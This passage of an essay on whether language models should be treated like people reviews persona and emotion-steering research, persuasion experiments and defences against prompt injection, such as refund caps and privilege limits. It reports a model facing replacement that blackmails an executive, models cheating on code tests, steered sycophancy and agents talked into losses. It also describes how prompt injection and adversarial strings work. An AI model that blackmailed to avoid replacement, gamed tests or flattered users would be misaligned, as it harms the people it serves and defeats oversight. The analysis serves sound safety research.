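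Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated the users and that none of their three models was among the most capable. They also don't take a model's talk about its inner life at face value. When Qwen encouraged a simulated user who believed the model was becoming conscious, they attributed this to sycophancy, though they would not want a model to deny outright that it could have experiences.

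### Steering emotions

To have a psychology, a character needs states that affect what it does, not just a position on an axis. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "desperate" and "calm", and computed a direction for each emotion from the model's activations.

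The resulting directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When messages about taking a painkiller differed only in the dose, the "terrified" direction was more active if the dose was dangerous. The directions also affected the model's choices between activities. Strengthening "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess. On the usual version of that scale, a model that had been evenly split between two activities would then choose the higher-scoring one 77 per cent of the time.

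The researchers also steered the model in situations that could prompt it to misbehave. In one, it played a company's email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him 22 per cent of the time. In others, it had to write code to pass tests that could be passed only by cheating.

| Conduct | Direction | When weakened (%) | When strengthened (%) |
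|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0 | 72 |
| Blackmail | Calm | 66 | 0 |
| Cheating on code tests | Desperate | about 5 | about 70 |
| Cheating on code tests | Calm | about 65 | about 10 |

The coding figures come from steering twice as strongly. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of the model for the blackmail tests because the final one too often recognised that it was in a test.

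A direction derived from short stories changed both blackmail and cheating, which have little in common as text. In one coding example, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in its words. The functional claim requires a single internal state that affects many kinds of behavior, and these results come close to showing one. However, they concern emotions, not deference or a sense of obligation.

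The results on sycophancy are closer to Cialdini's liking principle. Strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to give in to users or endorse their mistaken beliefs, and weakening them made it harsher. When a user thought his paintings predicted the future, the model normally suggested coincidence, but with "loving" strengthened it called his painting "a profound gift". The researchers strengthened the emotion directly, so the experiment doesn't show that users' compliments have the same effect. To show that, they would have to find that a compliment makes "loving" more active before the model answers, and that cancelling this increase removes the compliment's effect.

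The emotion directions work in much the same way for any speaker, including the Assistant and characters called only Person 1 and Person 2. They track the emotion relevant to the current passage. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting record of any one character's mood, but the model can recover a character's earlier state by looking back at the text. The model seems to have a general ability to portray people under the influence of emotions, which it also applies to the Assistant.

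Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions. They stress that the states don't imply subjective experience and may work quite differently from human emotions. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab, calls it debatable whether the results can teach us about emotion in biological brains.

### Who gives way in the Wharton scenes?

In the 2026 Wharton scene with the famous scientist, the model may only have been predicting what the student would do. On the character account, the Assistant is a character who plays the student, and the scientist's name might sway the Assistant as well as the student.

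The role doesn't determine what the model will say, however. When Lu and colleagues told Llama to be an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt harmful businesses, it suggested vandalism. After they steered it towards the Assistant end, it still answered but suggested boycotts. An Assistant playing the student could likewise have given a harmless reply in his voice. When the model gave the restricted answer, the Assistant's own caution had failed too, and the Wharton design can't show whether the scientist's name contributed to that failure.

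An experiment could separate these possibilities with the insult request. The model plays a student, and either a famous AI researcher or a stranger asks the student to call him a jerk. The table shows what should happen to the extra compliance that the famous name produces:

| Change to the scene | If the model only predicts the student | If the name also sways the Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt describes a student who ignores rank | The extra compliance disappears | Some of it remains |
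| The model says in the third person what the student would do | The name changes the prediction as much as it changed compliance | The name changes the prediction less |
| The scene ends, and the researcher or stranger asks the Assistant itself for an insult | The name makes no difference | The Assistant complies more often with the researcher |

For the last row, the experimenter should write the student's reply and use the same reply in both versions. Otherwise an insult in the scene could set a pattern for the next one. The case of the student who ignores rank may give the clearest result, because it keeps the famous name in the prompt but removes the student's reason to defer.

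Another test could check whether praise affects text outside the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks. Heads meant an easy probability problem and tails meant a request to help harm people. When the model continued the user's sentence, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, the trained model favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the pretrained model typically gave each outcome about half the probability. An experimenter could adapt this by making heads mean that the Assistant insults the user, and by starting the message with praise for either the model or humans. If praise for the model made heads more likely, it would be affecting text that the Assistant doesn't speak. The cause would still be uncertain, since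 the network might have preferences of its own or the Assistant's traits might affect everything the network writes.

### Objections

Critics can reply that the character is only a way of speaking. If the model insults the user, it was playing an easy-going assistant, and if it refuses, it was playing a strict one. The account can be made to fit either result afterwards, so it doesn't predict which will occur. This criticism could apply to Shanahan and colleagues, who set out to provide a vocabulary. Marks and colleagues have a better answer because their account has implications for how training generalises, but most of their evidence consists of results that were already known. Researchers could test a new prediction by extending the Pangolin experiment. They would train a model on statements that Pangolin is never moved by compliments, without showing it any conversations. If compliments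 then lost their effect when the model played Pangolin, but not when it played another assistant, the character would explain something that the wording of the prompt doesn't.

One could object that a stable character whose internal states affect its conduct simply has a psychology. In the functional sense, this seems largely right. Unlike a desperate clerk in a novel, a model with access to email can send a real threat. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one looks "a little moot" once its actions have real effects. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, though they are more wary of attributing them to the network. Neither position implies that the model or its character feels anything.

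The word "stable" is harder to justify. A user's next message can move a model far from its default character, whereas a person under pressure remains the same person. Marks and colleagues also describe a possible network that has learned to pick whichever character will keep the user engaged, even though no character has that aim. Flattery might make such a network switch to a more obliging character without persuading the previous one. The network would then tend to yield to flattery, but that tendency would not be part of any character's psychology.

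Some failures don't seem to fit any character. When a user's message contained only an unfilled placeholder from a computer program, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with what looked like the rest of the program. Marks and colleagues accept that the model had stopped playing the Assistant and was continuing the code. They say that meaningless strings that defeat refusals work by causing faults in the network, much as getting an author drunk makes him write a character badly. Attackers find such strings by searching for anything that makes the answer begin with agreement, and a character who starts by agreeing will usually continue.

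This is a plausible account of those strings. But if every human-like response belongs to the character and every strange one is a fault in the network, no response could count against the theory. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything a model does, so they need an independent way to recognise a fault. For unusual lettering, researchers could ask the model whether it should refuse the request. If the model answers incorrectly, it probably misread the request. If it answers correctly but complies anyway, a reading fault can't explain why it complied.

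## Should models be treated as humans?

Treating a language model as a human can mean four different things:

- Prediction: expecting it to react to praise, rank or a deadline as a person would.
- Defence: protecting it with the limits and checks that companies use to protect their staff from fraudsters.
- Description: using human words for it, such as "gullible" or "eager to please".
- Moral regard: giving weight to its interests for its own sake.

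Someone can use human psychology to predict a model's behavior without believing that they owe it moral consideration or that it has a mind like ours. Readers use what they know about people to predict what a character in a novel will do, and they may call him vain or timid, but they owe him nothing. Most people think they owe a dog some kindness, though they don't expect it to respond to a person's job title. A bank sets withdrawal limits for both cashiers and cash machines without supposing that the machines have a psychology. So a company can decide how to protect its chatbot before anyone knows why flattery works on it, and proof that chatbots can suffer wouldn't show that they defer to authority.

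### Human words

Human words for models have become more common even in technical papers. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured the trend in the abstracts of computer science papers. For each mention of a system, network or model, they had a small language model estimate which pronoun could take its place. A sentence counted as anthropomorphic if the human pronouns were more probable:

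log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)] > 0

The share of abstracts of language model papers with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40 per cent in January 2023 to 48 per cent in December 2024. The measure detects wording rather than belief, so many of these researchers may not have meant the wording literally.

Ibrahim and Cheng worry more about the assumptions that can come with the words. One is that talking with a model works like talking with a person. They say this assumption has led to some useful results, such as chat windows, but can also lead researchers to neglect input formats that suit models better. They want researchers to think about models in both human and non-human terms.

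Goedecke's blog post *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs* defends using human words for models because they are efficient. For example, calling GPT-4o more obsequious than o3 describes a real difference, and a longer description of the text each produces would add little. Goedecke was replying to Halvar Flake, who argues that words such as "goals" and "ethics" are a mistake because a model only maps one sequence of language to another. Hart's column in The Verge also defends psychological language as useful shorthand. EPIC, an American privacy group, disagrees and wants people to describe these systems consistently as "products—not people".

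The word "obsequious" is harmless when it summarises answers that anyone can read and count. But the claim that GPT-4o agreed because it wanted the user to like it adds a cause, and there is much less evidence for that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of mismatch between how human a system seems and how much evidence there is for the capacities people attribute to it.

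### Moral regard

Goedecke also has a moral reason for describing models in human terms. He doubts that they have an inner life but isn't certain. People in the past often wrongly denied that others had inner lives, as Descartes did with animals, so he would rather err on the side of empathy. He also thinks bullying something human-like may be bad for the bully, even if it harms nobody else.

The persuasion experiments provide little evidence about whether models should be treated as humans, because a model could be swayed by a famous name whether or not it felt anything. Giving models moral consideration would also change little about security. Employers have moral obligations to their clerks but still limit how much they can refund.

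### Human psychology as a guide to behaviour

Human psychology has been a good source of hypotheses about models, but a poor guide to the size of an effect and sometimes to its direction. The Wharton researchers tested seven persuasion principles from Cialdini's list, and all seven had some effect. But asking for too much first made Opus 5 more compliant and Gemini 3.1 Pro less so, and knowing human psychology would not have helped anyone predict the strange mistakes that Schneier and Sanders describe.

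Meincke and colleagues nevertheless draw too sharp a contrast when they call the vulnerability they found "sociological, not technical". They argue that an attacker needs only tactics that everyone knows, but the fault those tactics exploit is still in the model. They are more convincing when they recommend that social psychologists, who have studied authority, group identity and social proof for more than a century, help find out when models respond in ways similar to people and how to prevent it.

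Psychologists' methods may be more useful here than their findings. Psychologists are used to writing control conditions that differ from the test condition in only one respect, and they could run the same experiment on people. Much of the research on models lacks such controls, a human comparison, or both.

### The case against treating models like staff

Three publications from the winter of 2025–26 supply the main argument against defending a model as one would defend an employee. Put together, it has three premises and a conclusion:

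1. People resist most manipulation because they have instincts, social learning, workplace procedures and a reflex to stop when something seems wrong.
2. Language models lack these defences.
3. Models also draw no firm line between instructions and data, so their weakness lies in how they work and has little in common with human credulity.
4. A company therefore shouldn't rely on a model's judgement as it relies on a clerk's.

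#### What protects a person

The first two premises come from Schneier and Raghavan's January 2026 essay, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*. They imagine a driver at a fast-food window who orders a burger and, in the same request, tells the worker to hand over the cash in the drawer. Almost all workers would refuse. They have a sense of what is normal and are especially careful about anything they can't undo. They have learned from other people whom to trust, and they remember who has cheated them. Their employer has also given them procedures to follow and a manager to ask. If something still feels wrong, they stop and think again, which Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex.

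They acknowledge that these defences fail. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man phoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. Such frauds take time because the caller has to make the victim believe a false account of the situation. The premise is therefore true of crude approaches and less true of patient ones, although Hofling's nurses complied with a stranger's phone call after little persuasion.

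#### What models lack

A chatbot asked whether the worker at the fast-food window should hand over the money will say no. But according to Schneier and Raghavan, it can't tell whether it is actually serving customers or only answering a question about a hypothetical worker. People weigh what they see, who is asking and what their job allows, while a model, they say, reduces all of this to similarity between texts. They also call models "naive" and "gullible", although they apologize for writing that a model doesn't "know" something.

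The claim about text similarity is probably too strong, since the emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude respond to meaning as well as wording. Other parts of the premise may not stay true for long. Schneier and Raghavan themselves describe models' overconfidence and obsequiousness as training choices and the missing reflex as an engineering deficiency. In the 2026 Wharton study, some models' reasoning included remarks on the user's flattery. OpenAI says that after an update in December 2025, ChatGPT's browser agent detected a planted instruction it had previously followed and asked the user how to proceed. A single example from the developer is weak evidence of a general reflex, but it suggests that training can produce something like one.

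Social learning is the firmest part of the premise. A clerk remembers the customer who cheated him last week, and a model usually doesn't.

#### No firm line between instructions and data

The third premise comes from the December 2025 article in which David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared models with databases. Like Kellogg, he points out that programmers can make a database keep instructions and data apart. A model, however, only predicts the next token, regardless of who wrote the earlier ones. Developers can mark outside material as data or train the model to give instructions priority, but both methods only make an attack less likely to succeed.

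David C therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C argues that they can't fully fix a language model and should instead limit the harm it can do.

Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion supports this, since the style of a passage affected their models' activations more than the tag marking its source did. But a clerk has no firm line between instructions and data either. He hears his manager and a fraudster in the same way, and nothing in his brain marks the manager's voice as binding. He is safer because he has other evidence, such as a face, a badge or a phone number he can call back, while a chatbot often has only the text. The comparison with staff is therefore less mistaken than the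 third premise implies. It also suggests a remedy, which is to let other software check who is asking.

#### The Decoder's objection

OpenAI has compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which nobody has fully solved either. *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, a December 2025 news article in The Decoder, criticizes this comparison. It argues that social engineering exploits human weaknesses, such as inattention and trust, while prompt injection exploits the architecture of language models. People can learn to spot a fraud, but only OpenAI can repair the model. The Decoder believes the comparison shifts responsibility onto users or suggests that they should accept agents that fall for scams.

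The point about architecture, like role confusion, fits prompt injection but doesn't explain the Wharton results, because the persuasive words in those experiments came from the user.

The claim that training can fix people but not models is also doubtful. In *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, Zeltser argues from experience in security that telling staff to be suspicious of links failed because they needed links to do their work. He recommends teaching specific procedures instead, including when to ask a person for help. Models can also improve with training. Irpan and colleagues showed this for jailbreaks, and OpenAI regularly retrains its browser agent on attacks that currently work against it.

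The Decoder makes a stronger argument about responsibility. Customers can't retrain ChatGPT, so most of the responsibility falls on OpenAI. That would be true even if the model had a fully human psychology, because an employer is also responsible when a gullible clerk is deceived.

### What OpenAI borrows from customer service

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) develops the comparison. It reports that, in the company's experience, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering and depend less on blunt commands. It gives no counts and only one example, an attack from outside researchers that succeeded in half of their tests. The claim concerns what attackers write and doesn't establish whether their messages work through anything like trust.

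The practical argument doesn't depend on whether models have human-like psychology. Some companies put a filter in front of a model to catch malicious text. If the text is a plausible lie, the filter has to recognise it, often without the facts that would expose it. OpenAI concludes that designers should also limit what a successful lie can do.

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and gift cards. He acts for the company but listens all day to outsiders, some of whom mislead or threaten him. A sensible employer assumes he will sometimes make a mistake, so the payment system limits what he can give away. OpenAI advises designers to ask what controls a human would need in the same position. In ChatGPT, for example, separate software checks whether the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either asks the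 user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

This partly answers The Decoder's objection because the company builds the control, but the user may still have to judge a confirmation request. OpenAI also expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person. That is a forecast from a company that sells such models, and it still advises adding the limits.

Like OpenAI, David C recommends limits that ordinary software enforces, but he argues from the difference between a model and a database rather than the similarity between a model and a clerk.

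### Where a chatbot differs from a clerk

An attacker can try again without making the model wary. Suppose that a fraudulent message has a 1 per cent chance of success, and that each attempt is independent (both are simplifying assumptions). The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

which is 63 per cent after 100 attempts. A clerk would stop listening long before that, but a model that meets each attempt in a new conversation never gets suspicious, as Kellogg noticed. OpenAI tests its own agent with an automated attacker that tries a message in a simulation, studies the agent's response, revises the message and repeats the process. The operator of a chatbot can still watch for failed attempts. David C advises keeping detailed logs, since attackers usually have to refine their approach and leave a trail of failures. Monitoring software can then do the job that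 suspicion does in a clerk.

Companies also run many copies of the same model, which can share a weakness. If each of 1,000 clerks has a 1 per cent chance of believing a certain story, about ten will believe it. With 1,000 copies of a model, there may instead be a 1 per cent chance that all of them accept the story and a 99 per cent chance that none do. The average is ten in both cases, but an attack that works on the model succeeds 1,000 times rather than about ten. The contrast is less extreme in practice, because copies of a model can answer the same message differently. An attacker can also practise on one copy before approaching another.

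Retraining can also change every copy of a model, so one update can remove a weakness from all of them overnight. No fraud course could do that for a workforce. But switching to a new model is like replacing a company's entire staff at once. Jordan found that even models from the same developer responded in opposite ways to the same technique, so the company would have to repeat its tests.

An operator can erase a conversation from a model's context, which is impossible with a human clerk's memory. Schneier and Raghavan report that when a model has gone wrong, Willison clears the conversation instead of arguing with it. This helps against slow frauds, which depend on trust built over many exchanges. It also removes the signs of an attack from the model's context, so the operator needs to keep a separate copy of the conversation.

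Finally, a clerk who gives away his employer's money may lose his job or face prosecution. That risk makes him careful and gives him an excuse to refuse when a customer presses him. A chatbot faces neither consequence. Telling it that its job is at stake would only add a sentence to the prompt, and threats made very little difference in the Wharton group's exam tests. However, a chatbot has no need for money, so the company using it needn't worry that it will keep the refunds for itself.

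### The case of a refund agent

Suppose an online shop lets a chatbot give refunds, and a customer writes that his £40 refund never arrived. He may be telling the truth. The table shows what happens to the safeguards the shop would use for a clerk:

| Safeguard for a clerk | Does it carry over? | What the chatbot needs |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on each refund | Yes | Payment software that enforces the limit, since a limit written only in the prompt is more text to argue with |
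| A check of the order records | Yes | Software that confirms the refund is outstanding before any money moves |
| A manager's approval | Only if the manager is independent | A person, or a system with different weaknesses |
| Fraud training | Partly | Retraining, followed by tests that it still helps honest customers |
| Wariness of repeat callers | No | Software that counts attempts across conversations |
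| Fear of dismissal | No | An operator who bears the losses and so has a reason to prevent them |
| The slow pace of human work | No | A limit on the total refunded each day |

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) provides some evidence on these points. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had versions of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's offices. In the first phase, employees talked the AI shopkeeper into selling goods at a loss. In the second phase, Anthropic made it check prices and delivery times with research tools before answering customers. Anthropic counted this checklist, which could equally be given to a human clerk, among the most effective changes. The shopkeeper also had no access to a payment system for buying stock, so a person had to approve every purchase.

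The AI manager, another agent built on the same model, was less successful. Its duties included stopping unwise generosity. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half, but the manager approved nearly 90 per cent of requests for lenient treatment. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic attributes this to blind spots that the two agents shared. Two human clerks with the same training would still be different people, so approval from a second person protects a shop better than approval from a second agent built on the same model.

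In another incident, an employee claimed without evidence that his whole department had voted for a certain name for the manager, and the shopkeeper believed him. This resembles Cialdini's social proof, but the shopkeeper may simply have believed what it read. Either way, checking the votes would have shown whether the claim was true.

Project Vend was not a controlled experiment, so the shop's improved profits can't show how much any one safeguard contributed. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the second phase, and its employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts. The figures for the manager's decisions are more informative because they show directly what it approved.

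#### Limiting the damage

The last row of the table is easy to overlook. A clerk who handles 60 refunds a day, with a limit of £50 each, can't lose more than £3,000. The shop may never have set a daily limit because the length of the working day already imposed one. A chatbot that handles 10,000 conversations a day under the same rule could lose £500,000. If n is the number of improper refunds, c the limit on each and D the limit on the day's total, the loss L satisfies

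L ≤ min(n × c, D)

With a daily limit of £5,000, the shop can't lose more than that, however many people deceive the chatbot.

The formula doesn't include the probability that a message persuades the model, or any reason why it might. The cap works equally well whether a sad story succeeds because the model has something like sympathy, because sad stories often come before refunds in its training text, or because the model treats the story as evidence. The cause still matters to the shop, because understanding it better might reduce how often fraud succeeds. Otherwise, fraud may use up the day's limit, and honest customers will then have to wait for a person.

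David C also recommends that a model processing someone's text have only that person's privileges, an idea from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. In the shop, a chatbot reading a customer's message could then request a refund, as the customer can, but couldn't grant one. Separate software or an employee would decide. This control has no real counterpart among staff, because a clerk who had to give up his authority whenever he opened a letter couldn't do his job. The rule limits the chatbot in a similar way, since it can no longer settle a complaint by itself.

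Schneier and Raghavan suspect that designers of AI agents can have only two of speed, intelligence and security. For the fast-food window, they would choose speed and security by using a narrowly trained model that takes food orders and refers everything else to a manager. A refund agent could likewise pay small refunds that match the records and pass the rest to a person.

This approach suits money because a shop can decide how much it is willing to lose, but access to an account is harder to divide up. In the Instagram takeovers, Meta's support chatbot seems to have lacked an adequate identity check and also a supervisor, since 404 Media reports that people who lost their accounts said they had no way to reach a human. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, accepts that Meta could block the particular tactic but says that nobody can block all tactics of this kind, and concludes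 that chatbots aren't trustworthy enough for this job. David C similarly advises that a system may not be a good use for a language model if it can't tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution.
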